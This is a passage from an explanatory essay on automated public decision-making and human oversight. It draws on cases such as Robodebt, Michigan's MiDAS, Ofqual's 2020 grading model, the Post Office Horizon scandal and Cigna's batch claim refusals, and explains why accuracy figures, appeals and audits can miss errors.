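ProPublica identified at least two dozen of those contracts that the department went on to end, but could not establish the total. One paid for the maintenance of a gene sequencing machine used in developing cancer treatments. The engineer accepted that the program made mistakes and told ProPublica that he would never advise anyone to simply follow its output. He said other people reviewed the list before the department cancelled anything. Any reviewers would have had a strong warning of errors, because the list showed an identical price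 for more than a thousand contracts, which would be a remarkable coincidence and would put their combined cost at over $34 billion.

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of what came before. If a program prompts it for a contract's value and the pages provided don't state one, a dollar figure is still a likely continuation. The invented figure looks like any other, whereas a rule-based program would usually leave the field empty, which at least shows that something is missing.

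The Veterans Affairs tool used cheap, dated models, so it is not a fair test of the technology at its best. Newer models can take in a whole contract at once. Developers can also instruct a model to answer "not stated" when appropriate and to quote the passage it relied on, which makes invented answers easier to catch. Because the tool judged contracts, it is only an indirect guide to what would happen in a benefits office. But benefit claims often depend on something that is not in the file, such as an unreported hospital stay, and giving the model more pages does not help with that.

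Language models could still help with some of the failures described above. The Arkansas form recorded no foot problems, but a discharge letter or a nurse's note would almost certainly have mentioned the amputation, and a model that compared the documents could flag the contradiction for an official. A payslip or an employer's letter in a Robodebt file could have shown when a job began, and a receptionist's note could show that a jobseeker came in that afternoon. Using a model to find a passage that an official can check in a minute is safer than asking it for a verdict, provided that the official still reads the passage and does not treat the model flagging nothing as proof that nothing is wrong.

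### No step that compares the result with the person

All four processes had some kind of check. Robodebt compared one agency's income figures with another's, and the Australian employment department tested its code against its business rules. These checks could not reveal the job that began in January or the appointment kept a few hours late, because no step required anyone to compare the result with the person's actual circumstances.

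Involving a person in the process does not guarantee that anyone compares the outcome with the facts of the case. Under the compliance framework, an official considered each person's third failure, but only to decide whether the excuse was good enough, and the computer cancelled the payment before there was any result to object to. In Arkansas, the assessor who recorded the amputee's answers knew about the missing foot but did not set the hours of care, and the officials who had to justify those hours could not explain how they had been determined.

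## Why a high accuracy figure does not settle the matter

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match a chosen standard of correctness. Suppose officials decide a million claims a year and get 5% of them wrong, while a program would get 2% wrong. If the program replaced the officials, 30,000 fewer people a year would get a wrong decision. Anyone who opposes the switch because the program sometimes makes an absurd decision has to explain why those 30,000 people should get wrong decisions instead.

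Sales (2024), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* that accuracy also serves the rule of law. He points out that an official handling welfare or immigration claims cannot check her reasoning against every past decision for consistency. He also cites research in which doctors assessed heart scans more accurately with the help of AI, although that is evidence for people working with software rather than for software alone.

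A high accuracy figure would come close to settling the matter if every error did the same harm, errors fell on people at random, and someone had counted them properly.

### When the thing sought is rare

Suppose 1% of 100,000 benefit claimants are committing fraud, and a program correctly classifies 95% of the guilty and 95% of the innocent. It flags 950 of the 1,000 guilty claimants and 4,950 of the 99,000 innocent ones, so about 84% of the 5,900 people it flags are innocent.

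For any fraud rate b, if the program flags a share s of the guilty and a share f of the innocent, the innocent share of those flagged is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + sb].

With the figures above, the share of flagged people who committed no fraud is 0.0495 / 0.059, or 0.84. The program is still 95% accurate. But a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate, so an agency that chose by accuracy alone would pick the one that catches no fraud.

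The 95% program is still useful. A claimant picked at random has a 1 in 100 chance of being guilty, while a flagged claimant has about a 1 in 6 chance. Investigators could find most of the fraud by opening 5,900 files instead of 100,000. The harm comes when an agency treats a flag as a finding of fraud and stops payments. For even half of the flagged claimants to be guilty, the program would have to flag fewer than 1% of innocent claimants.

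The same arithmetic applies to officials. If they judged 90% of the innocent and 90% of the guilty correctly, 92% of the people they suspected would be innocent. The rarity of fraud is therefore a good reason to add a second check that uses different evidence, but not a reason to prefer people to software. If the second check were also right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent of the program's, the number of innocent people under suspicion would fall from 4,950 to about 250, though the check would also clear about 48 of the guilty. The gain would be much smaller if an investigator only reread the data the program used, because the investigator would tend to repeat its mistakes.

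### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Imagine two systems that each decide 100,000 cases with 98% accuracy. When the first makes an error, it puts someone in the wrong payment band, which costs them A$5 a fortnight. The second assesses home care, and when it makes an error, it takes all help away from someone who cannot wash or eat alone. The first system's 2,000 errors add up to A$260,000 a year, which the agency can repay with interest. The 2,000 people who lost their carers may have gone hungry or fallen, and back payments cannot undo that.

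If errors of kind i occur in a share pᵢ of decisions and each does harm hᵢ, the average harm per decision is p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …. Comparing systems by accuracy alone treats every kind of error as equally harmful. Hardly anyone would say that a small underpayment is as bad as losing a carer, though a defender of accuracy can fairly object that people will never agree on how many small underpayments would be as bad. An agency can avoid much of that argument by reporting severe errors separately.

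The severity of errors also matters when comparing software with officials. Nurses who set hours of care by judgement might often be slightly wrong, while software like that used in Arkansas might be exactly right in most cases and badly wrong in the rest. The software would then have the higher accuracy figure, but its errors would account for nearly all the people left in serious trouble.

### Ten thousand people with the same problem

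If one per cent of a million decisions are wrong, 10,000 people are affected. If a thousand officials each decide a thousand claims and get ten wrong, the mistakes will usually be of many kinds, such as misreading a payslip or overlooking a letter. If errors are independent from year to year, a claimant's chance of getting a wrong decision two years running is one in 10,000.

A program can have a 1% error rate because of a single faulty rule, such as one that stops payments to every parent whose child is in hospital. This is a systematic error, meaning one that recurs in every case of the same kind. The agency can truthfully report 99% accuracy even though the program decides these parents' claims wrongly every time.

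Sales notes that the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to official decisions in England and Wales, has no formal process for examining claims that involve the same algorithm together. He suggests that courts use pilot cases or group litigation, since otherwise each of the 10,000 might have to prove the same fault separately.

Officials make systematic errors too, as the Dutch grant officials did when they gave a girl less because she could sew. A fault in software can be easier to fix, because one correction applies to every future case, whereas retraining a thousand officials takes months and may not work. But this helps only once somebody has found the fault and the agency acts on it. Australia's employment department took months to stop the unlawful cancellations even after lawyers had noticed the problem.

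Publishing accuracy separately for different groups would expose some of these faults, but not all. A program that reads just 20 yes-or-no facts can encounter more than a million combinations, and nobody will think to test most of them.

### A model that was right about the records

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether learned models could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks, which are hard for people to interpret, did best. On one set of records, they rated a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

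Another program in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

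An accuracy test would not have revealed the danger. Researchers usually test a model on records held back from the same collection, and the asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care. Correcting the rule would, if anything, have lowered the model's score. A more powerful method would not have helped either, because the records could not show what happens to asthmatics without intensive care.

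The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it. They could have corrected how the neural networks handled asthma too, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

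This caution looks justified. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the old study, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected the same cause for both patterns, which the original project had not noticed. Their model was also slightly more accurate than the less readable ones they compared it with.

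*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticizes the 2015 paper for patching the asthma weight when the real fault was that the model didn't predict what its users wanted to know. The criticism seems right, because the model estimated the risk of death under the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care. Changing the weight means guessing a risk that the records don't contain. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which demonstrates a tool for editing such models, gives asthmatics an average risk and acknowledges that the true risk may be higher.

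In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) similarly describes the original model as correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will probably happen to patients, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A model that is safe for one purpose can therefore be dangerous for another, even though its accuracy figure is the same.

### England's exam grades in 2020

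England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of COVID-19, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to grade students. Teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The estimates looked too generous because they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% at A level, the exams that students take at about 18 and universities use for admissions.

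For all but small classes, Ofqual's model used teachers' rankings of their students rather than the grades the teachers had proposed. It took a school's grades in a subject from the previous three years, adjusted them for the current students' earlier exam results, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) includes an example of a school where 6 of 89 students had received an A* and 4 had failed. For a class of 30 with similar earlier results, those proportions come to about two A* grades and one fail. If the class had three outstanding students, one would probably miss out on an A*, and the lowest-ranked student could fail even if the teacher thought her work deserved a pass.

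Ofqual tested the model on data from 2019, when students had sat real exams. In 51 of 55 A level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding the smallest classes. But A levels have only seven possible results, including a fail. If a student got a B, a prediction of A, B or C counted as close enough, although a student can lose a university place over one grade.

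Exact matches were much less common. *How reliable are component grades as predictors of qualification grades?* (Gill, 2020) compared the model with shortened versions of real exams. In A level computing, the model was within one grade for 97.2% of students but exactly right for only 49.2%. In GCSE mathematics, taken at about 16, it was exactly right for 73.5%, which made it about as accurate as a single 20-mark test.

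Even these figures assumed that teachers would rank their students perfectly. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so its test ranked the students by their actual exam marks, which nobody would have in 2020.

Ofqual argued that ordinary marking is also imprecise, and that the model's accuracy was in a similar range to the probability that an examiner's marks would produce the grade a senior examiner would have given. This is fair as a comparison of averages, but an examiner who makes a mistake has at least read the student's work, whereas the model relied heavily on the results of earlier students at the same school.

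Students received their A level results on 13 August. In England the model had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' assessments by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. After a few days of protest, Ofqual gave way. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) records the decision to award the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher.

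The other three UK countries had used similar models and also reissued their grades. A review of all four, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), reported that the regulators had checked for widening gaps between groups of students and found none. But they had done little human review of individual results before releasing them, and had expected appeals to deal with any problems. According to the review, it was predictable that people would object when a grade was far from the teacher's prediction, and the regulators should have examined such cases beforehand.

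Nobody can know how many grades were wrong, because the students never sat the exams. The government had asked Ofqual for a likely grade for each student and a national pattern of grades similar to other years. A model can reproduce that pattern while giving many students the wrong grade.

### Where an accuracy figure comes from

An agency that claims 99% accuracy must have compared its program's decisions with something. The pneumonia researchers could compare predictions with recorded deaths. Benefit agencies usually have no such outcome to check against, so someone who knows the law has to decide a sample of cases again, preferably without seeing the program's answer. If the agency tests the program only against its own business rules, as the Australian employment department did, the test cannot reveal that a rule is wrong. If the agency assumes that unchallenged decisions are correct,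 it counts every unchallenged error as a success.

The fraud program's 95% figure also depends on human checking. To learn what share of guilty people the program catches, investigators have to check a random sample of the people it did not flag. This is expensive and mostly turns up innocent people, so it is tempting to cut. Without it, the agency knows only about the fraud the program found.

Checking a sample of decisions can also miss errors. If an auditor rechecks 300 files and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be 1%, because a program with that rate would produce a clean sample about one time in twenty. Rare faults are even harder to find. If a bad rule affects 100 people in a million, a random sample of 1,000 files will miss all of them nine times out of ten. An official or a relative who knows one of those 100 people is more likely to notice the fault first.

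The people who check the program's decisions make mistakes too. If they are right about 95% of yes-or-no cases, a perfect program will appear to be 95% accurate. When they disagree with the program, somebody has to reopen the file to find out whether the checker or the program was wrong.

An accuracy figure therefore depends on oversight, meaning the ways people watch, question, correct or stop a system. But an auditor can count errors without having the power to correct them, so the claim that officials must be able to change individual results needs separate arguments.

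### Why accuracy still matters

Returning a decision to people does not make it right. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* later found that teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than those of previous years. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. The evaluation found no sign that teachers had introduced substantial bias, but Ofqual had been right to worry that they would be generous.

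Even careful reviewers cannot make up for a program with a high error rate. Suppose software gets 20% of a million decisions wrong, and the agency has enough staff to recheck 50,000 files chosen at random. If reviewers correct every mistake in those files, 190,000 people will still have a wrong decision. A program with a 2% error rate would produce only 20,000 wrong decisions, even with no review.

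## How absurd outcomes come to light

The person affected by a wrong decision is usually the first who could notice it, because she knows her own circumstances. To object in time, she also has to receive the decision, understand the reason for it and know where to send an answer. In Michigan, the state treated people's failure to answer its questions about their unemployment benefits as proof of fraud.

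### An unanswered questionnaire

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide fraud cases from October 2013 until August 2015. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five people accused of fraud, describes how the program worked. It compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had declared. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic notices had 10 days to reply, and everyone else had 14.

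If no reply came in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no means of determining, so it used a missed deadline or a ticked box as a proxy.

The program usually made these findings at night. It then sent notices demanding repayment of the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency took her tax refunds and, if those were not enough, part of her wages.

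Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, when she no longer had a reason to check it, and a year later found her guilty of fraud for not answering. It charged her US$7,095 in overpaid benefits and a US$28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails. Kristen Mendyk's notices went to an address she had left. The state took almost US$6,000 from her, and she said she learned of the findings only afterwards. She conceded that she had misreported her wages but called it a mistake. During her bankruptcy, however, she had formally admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency. Neither woman had done everything the agency required, but missing its messages is poor evidence that they intended to commit fraud.

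Even a claimant who read her notices would have had trouble answering them. The agency explained why it thought it had overpaid her, but not why it thought she had lied. And because a claimant sees only her own case, she can't tell whether the agency has made a mistake about her alone or about everyone whose employer reports wages the same way.

### Staff and complaints

Front-line staff see many cases, so they can more easily notice a pattern. Before MiDAS, the Michigan agency's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh. CSG, a consulting company that advised on the project, treated this reluctance as a fault in the agency's culture and recommended reversing it. It also suggested removing some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as saying that an overpayment resulted from a mistake.

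CSG recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed and that the questionnaire state the amount at stake. The agency ignored both suggestions. Its new form left out the facts behind the accusation, which the old one had included, and did not warn people that failing to respond would count against them. Staff still handled some cases, but they had to apply the same coded rules as the program, which required a finding of fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. An examiner who doubted that a claimant had lied could therefore still have to record fraud.

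A complaints office can connect complaints from people who have never met. If 300 people complain about a debt, and someone notices that most of them started a job halfway through the year, the cause is not hard to find. An office that files each complaint under "debts" and settles it separately will miss the pattern. Some of Robodebt's targets found each other through a social media campaign, #NotMyDebt, but Carney writes that ministers deflected the pressure from it.

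Complaints also come mainly from people who can see that something is wrong, so they seldom bring silent errors to light.

### What an overturn rate can and cannot tell

Neither the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that are changed on appeal, nor the share of refusals that stand shows how many people were wrongly refused. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, people appeal against 1,000 of the refusals, and the appeal body reverses 800 of them. Critics will say that the agency is wrong 80% of the time, and the agency will reply that 92% of its refusals stood.

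Assume that every appeal ends correctly. Then at least 800 refusals were wrong and at least 200 were right, and nothing is known about the other 9,000. If those were all correct, the agency wrongly refused 8% of claimants. If they were all wrong, it wrongly refused 98%. With N refusals, A appeals and R reversals, the true share lies somewhere between

R/N and (R + N − A)/N.

The range of possible error rates narrows when more people appeal, while a higher overturn rate shifts it upward without narrowing it. Some people who did not appeal had weaker cases, but others were ill, could not find help, or never opened the letter.

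The figures are similar for the private American insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own health cover for older and disabled people. These insurers often require doctors to get approval before treatment. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, counted nearly 53 million decisions on such requests in 2024, of which about 4.1 million were full or partial refusals. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and just over 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. By the formula above, insurers could have been wrong in about 9% to 98% of refusals. The figures do not separate refusals made by software from those made by people. Some appeals probably succeeded because a doctor sent in a missing document, and in those cases the original refusal may have been reasonable given the information the insurer had.

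Michigan is a rare case where an agency reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed. In December 2016 the agency reported on a first batch of 22,427 fraud findings. According to *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017), 20,965 of them, or 93%, turned out not to be fraud. Many accounts, including *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), give this first-batch figure as the error rate of MiDAS as a whole.

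The agency's full review, finished in August 2017, gave a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the program had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the program had referred to an investigator. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the investigators helped.

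Together that makes about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the findings that nobody appealed. Appeals had settled only 4,955 cases, about one in 14 of the total. Judges had upheld the agency in just 8% of misrepresentation cases, according to a 2016 audit reported by FOX 17 (2016). People who appealed seem to have had stronger cases than those who didn't, but if the agency had treated not appealing as acceptance, it would have left about 44,000 bad findings in place.

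The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, the accusation and the penalty were wrong, but the overpayment was real. However, the agency had an interest in describing the cases this way, and an interim count from three months earlier looks worse. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had helped to decide. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person was working in weeks when they claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period.

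### Two hundred rulings that changed nothing

The Australian tribunal that heard appeals against Robodebt debts correctly identified the fault. Carney counts about 210 decisions in which its first tier ruled against the scheme. The government appealed none of them. The first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its reasons, whereas an appeal would have led to a public hearing and ruling. The royal commission found that the department avoided appeals so it would not have to apply an adverse ruling to everyone.

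The department therefore cancelled or recalculated the debt of the person who had won and kept sending the same kind of debt to others. Even an agency acting in good faith might have missed the pattern. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that neither department involved had any system for reviewing tribunal decisions or for bringing important ones to senior officials.

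Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Claimants first had to go through two internal reviews, and officials sometimes delayed the formal decision required for an appeal. People who were already short of money and frightened of the agency had to persist through all this to reach someone who would tell them the sum was wrong.

Parliament has since tried to close these gaps by creating a new tribunal, which opened in October 2024. It can publish anonymised reasons and must report systemic problems to ministers and a revived oversight council. In August 2024, its predecessor had ruled against another way of spreading claimants' income across fortnights. The Department of Social Services paused recovery of the affected debts, and Carney gives it credit for this. But the Ombudsman records that the department then announced it would review the debts under its own reading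 of the law instead of the tribunal's. The new tribunal's president referred the problem to the oversight council in December 2024, and in March 2025 the council declined to hold an inquiry.

The Ombudsman also looked at how four large agencies learn from appeals. Only two had an agency-wide plan for doing so. Agencies were particularly poor at learning from cases they had settled, even though agencies often settle after realising they would lose.

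### Two hundred files at random

A random audit avoids the main weakness of appeals, because the auditor picks the files and it does not matter who was well enough to complain. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, a random sample of n files contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 200 files, that probability falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

If an auditor properly checks 200 files and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5%. By contrast, the thousand appeals in the invented case left a range of 90 percentage points for the possible error rate.

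Audits and appeals work well together. Suppose the auditor draws her 200 files from the 9,000 refusals that nobody appealed, and finds 20 wrong. That suggests about 900 errors among the 9,000. Adding the 800 reversals gives about 1,700 wrongful refusals, or 17% of claimants. Allowing for chance in the sample, the figure is probably between 14% and 22%.

To review a decision properly, an auditor has to do more than reread the file, which may leave out relevant facts. In the Michigan agency's interim count, 15% of reversals came from contacting the claimant and learning something new, and another 7.5% came from information that had arrived after the original decision. Auditors of benefit decisions therefore have to telephone people, which is slow, so reviewing 200 files is more realistic than reviewing 20,000.

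### Ombudsmen, auditors and reporters

An ombudsman can demand documents that claimants would not see, but whether this helps depends on what the agency hands over and what the ombudsman does with it. In January 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, the Australian government paused Robodebt, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating within the law, although lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. The government then resumed raising debts.

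Part of the explanation came out nine years later, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The Ombudsman's office was also at fault. Carney cites the royal commission's finding that the office left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. An investigation that ends like this does more harm than none, since the agency can cite it whenever anyone complains.

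Auditors find what they have been asked to look for. Carr recounts that, before MiDAS, Michigan's Auditor General criticised the unemployment agency for possibly missing millions of dollars in overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency bought an automated system partly because of that criticism. When the Auditor General's office examined the results in the 2016 audit, it found different failures.

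Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, told the local television station FOX 17 in 2016 that its reporting had helped uncover the problem, and he pressed the state to re-examine every case. A reporter needs someone whose case was plainly decided wrongly and who is willing to appear on television, so journalism is better at finding absurd outcomes than silent errors. Publicity can still expose silent errors if it makes an agency review the rest of its files, as happened in Michigan.

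### What the courts settled

Unlike the others, a court can stop a program altogether, but it does so late. It rules on the legal question before it, which may not be whether the program's decisions were right.

The first federal suit over MiDAS ended in an agreement, announced in February 2017, that barred the agency from resuming automatic fraud findings. State law now also forbids fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. Compensation took longer. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), claimants sued for damages in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, and in 2022 it held that they could seek damages under the state constitution. The state then settled for US$20 million.

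In January 2024, a judge approved the settlement, which covered about 3,000 people and gave them an average of less than US$7,000 each. Carr estimates that around 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The others had received refunds at most. Carr lists harms that refunds did not repair, including homes lost to foreclosure and bankruptcies that still show up in credit checks.

Cahoo's own case failed in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023). The lower court had already refused to let her and the other plaintiffs represent everyone affected, and only four plaintiffs were left. The appeals court ruled for the two agency supervisors they were suing because the four had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law. The ruling protects officials from paying damages where the law was unclear, but it does not mean that the fraud findings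 were sound.

In September 2019 the government's own Solicitor-General advised that Robodebt's use of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the Federal Court of Australia declared a debt unlawful in a case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received a demand. That order, made in open court, ended the scheme after 210 private rulings had failed to do so. Carney concludes that Robodebt fell because it was illegal, and that an equally inaccurate scheme with a proper basis in statute might have survived.

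On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier class action settlement. The anti-corruption commission had examined six people whom the royal commission referred to it, and found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled officials of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to the commission could not be used in a criminal trial.

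### Presuming that the computer works

Anyone who challenges a computer's figures in court needs evidence that the computer was wrong, and the other side usually holds that evidence. In the worst known example, the British Post Office required the people who ran its branches, known as sub-postmasters, to keep their accounts from 1999 on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of those it suspected of theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon.

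In England and Wales, prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't.

The presumption is sensible for a breath-testing device or a clock, and without it a defendant could hold up any trial by demanding proof that a phone records the time correctly. But Horizon was a network of thousands of terminals running software that engineers kept changing. A sub-postmaster could tell that the shortfall made no sense, but she had no access to the error logs, and the Post Office maintained that the system was robust. She needed the logs as evidence against the presumption, but it was hard to persuade a court to order their release without already having evidence.

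*Computer Weekly*, a trade magazine, published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. Ten years later, in December 2019, the High Court found in a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The legal presumption that a computer was working correctly, unless there is evidence to the contrary, still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

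Benefit agencies have made the same presumption even though no rule of evidence required it. Under Robodebt, the department inferred from an average that a person had under-reported her income, and left her to disprove it with payslips that might be seven years old. A fairer rule would put the burden on whoever holds the records. For example, an agency that relies on a program's output could be required to disclose the program's known faults and test results before asking anyone to disprove a figure.

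### Finding errors before anyone is harmed

All the channels described so far find faults only after a decision has gone out. The cheapest way for agencies to find some faults earlier is to test the program on invented cases with known answers. Someone who understands the purpose of the scheme writes down a set of facts and the right result before running the program. For Robodebt, the invented woman who starts work in January and owes nothing would have been enough to reveal the fault. For MiDAS, the tester could have invented a claimant who moves house and never gets the questionnaire, and another who ticks the wrong box and explains that it was a mistake.

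Someone other than the person who wrote the rules should write the test cases, since a programmer who believes in averaging will expect the averaged answer. Rerunning old cases whenever the software or the statute changes also helps, after checking that the expected answers are still legally correct. The Australian employment agencies missed that check when "must" became "may". The method is limited because people test only for what they can imagine. Absurd outcomes from earlier schemes help by supplying cases that somebody once failed to imagine.

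Parallel running can catch some of the remaining errors. For a few months, the program and officials decide the same real cases. The officials cannot see the program's answers, and only their decisions count. If the two disagree in 60 cases out of 1,000, someone reads those 60 files and finds out which decision was right. Reviewers can then focus on cases that probably contain an error, and real cases include odd circumstances that a tester would not think of. Parallel running won't reveal errors that the officials and the program share. In Michigan, where staff applied the program's own rules, the two would have agreed on nearly every unanswered questionnaire.

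Once the program is live, an agency can set an alarm on the number of decisions of each kind. Before Robodebt, officials raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, or 385 a week. If debts arose independently, chance would typically move the weekly figure by about 20 either way, so an alarm set at 450 would rarely go off by chance. Real caseloads vary more, so a sensible threshold would be higher. Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, far more than enough to set off such an alarm. In Michigan, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

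Anyone could notice either jump without statistics. But both governments had set out to recover more money, so the totals looked like success to the people running the programs. Such a jump is useful as a warning only if it is reported to someone who has no savings target and can hold back the letters until a few hundred cases have been checked.

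## What oversight, review and override mean, and what the law requires

An official may have the power to hold back a batch of letters or to change one claimant's result without having both. Laws and press releases tend to call both powers human oversight, which makes it hard to tell which one has been promised.

### Five things that people call oversight

Oversight includes everything from watching a system to stopping it. Override is an official's narrower power to replace the software's result in a case with her own decision. A review is a fresh look at a decision after the agency has made it, usually at the request of the person affected. The power to stop is the authority to suspend the software for everyone or for a whole class of cases. An explanation gives the person affected or the official handling the case the facts and rules that led to a result.

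An agency can have any one of these without the others. England's exam regulator had an external advisory group for its 2020 grading model, but the group couldn't change how the regulator used it, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The Australian tribunal could review Robodebt debts one at a time but could not stop the scheme. A department head can usually switch a program off for everyone, even if no caseworker can exempt a single person from it. A caseworker who may override a score but gets no explanation of it has to guess when to do so. A letter explaining the division by 26 would have shown a Robodebt claimant where the figure came from, but she would still have needed someone with the power to withdraw the debt.

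The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these differences. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that being kept in the loop by a colleague means getting information, whereas a control loop in engineering carries instructions back to the machine. Older research on aircraft automation treated monitoring and control separately. The paper also considers what a system does by default. If an official is too busy to act, debt notices that need her approval are not sent, while those she can only halt go out. The paper uses "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human to make a system look good without saying what the human does.

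### What a person needs in order to disagree

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, enough information to judge the result, real freedom to depart from it, and intentions that fit the job.

Effective oversight depends partly on knowing the case. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, so a human monitor can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable. A nurse who has seen the patient can make that judgment, but someone who has only the completed form usually can't.

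The official also has to know what the software leaves out. If she knows that the form can't record a hospital stay, she will check for one when a parent's payment stops. She can't rely on the software to flag the case, because it detects unusual cases only if its designers gave it a way to. The EDPS suggests, for example, that welfare software should pass a case to an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared.

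Even when the rules let officials override a decision, they may lack the authority or time to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. The rules allowed advisers to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

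Officials must also be able to disagree with the system without suffering for it. The EDPS refers to fear of consequences, and these can be as mild as missing a daily target for closed cases because every override needs a written justification. An agency could keep the justification so that others can check the override, and leave overridden cases out of the official's speed figures.

### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

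Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has a claims process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill to Cigna has one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the refusal.

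In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The report drew on internal records and interviews with former employees, who said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patient files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

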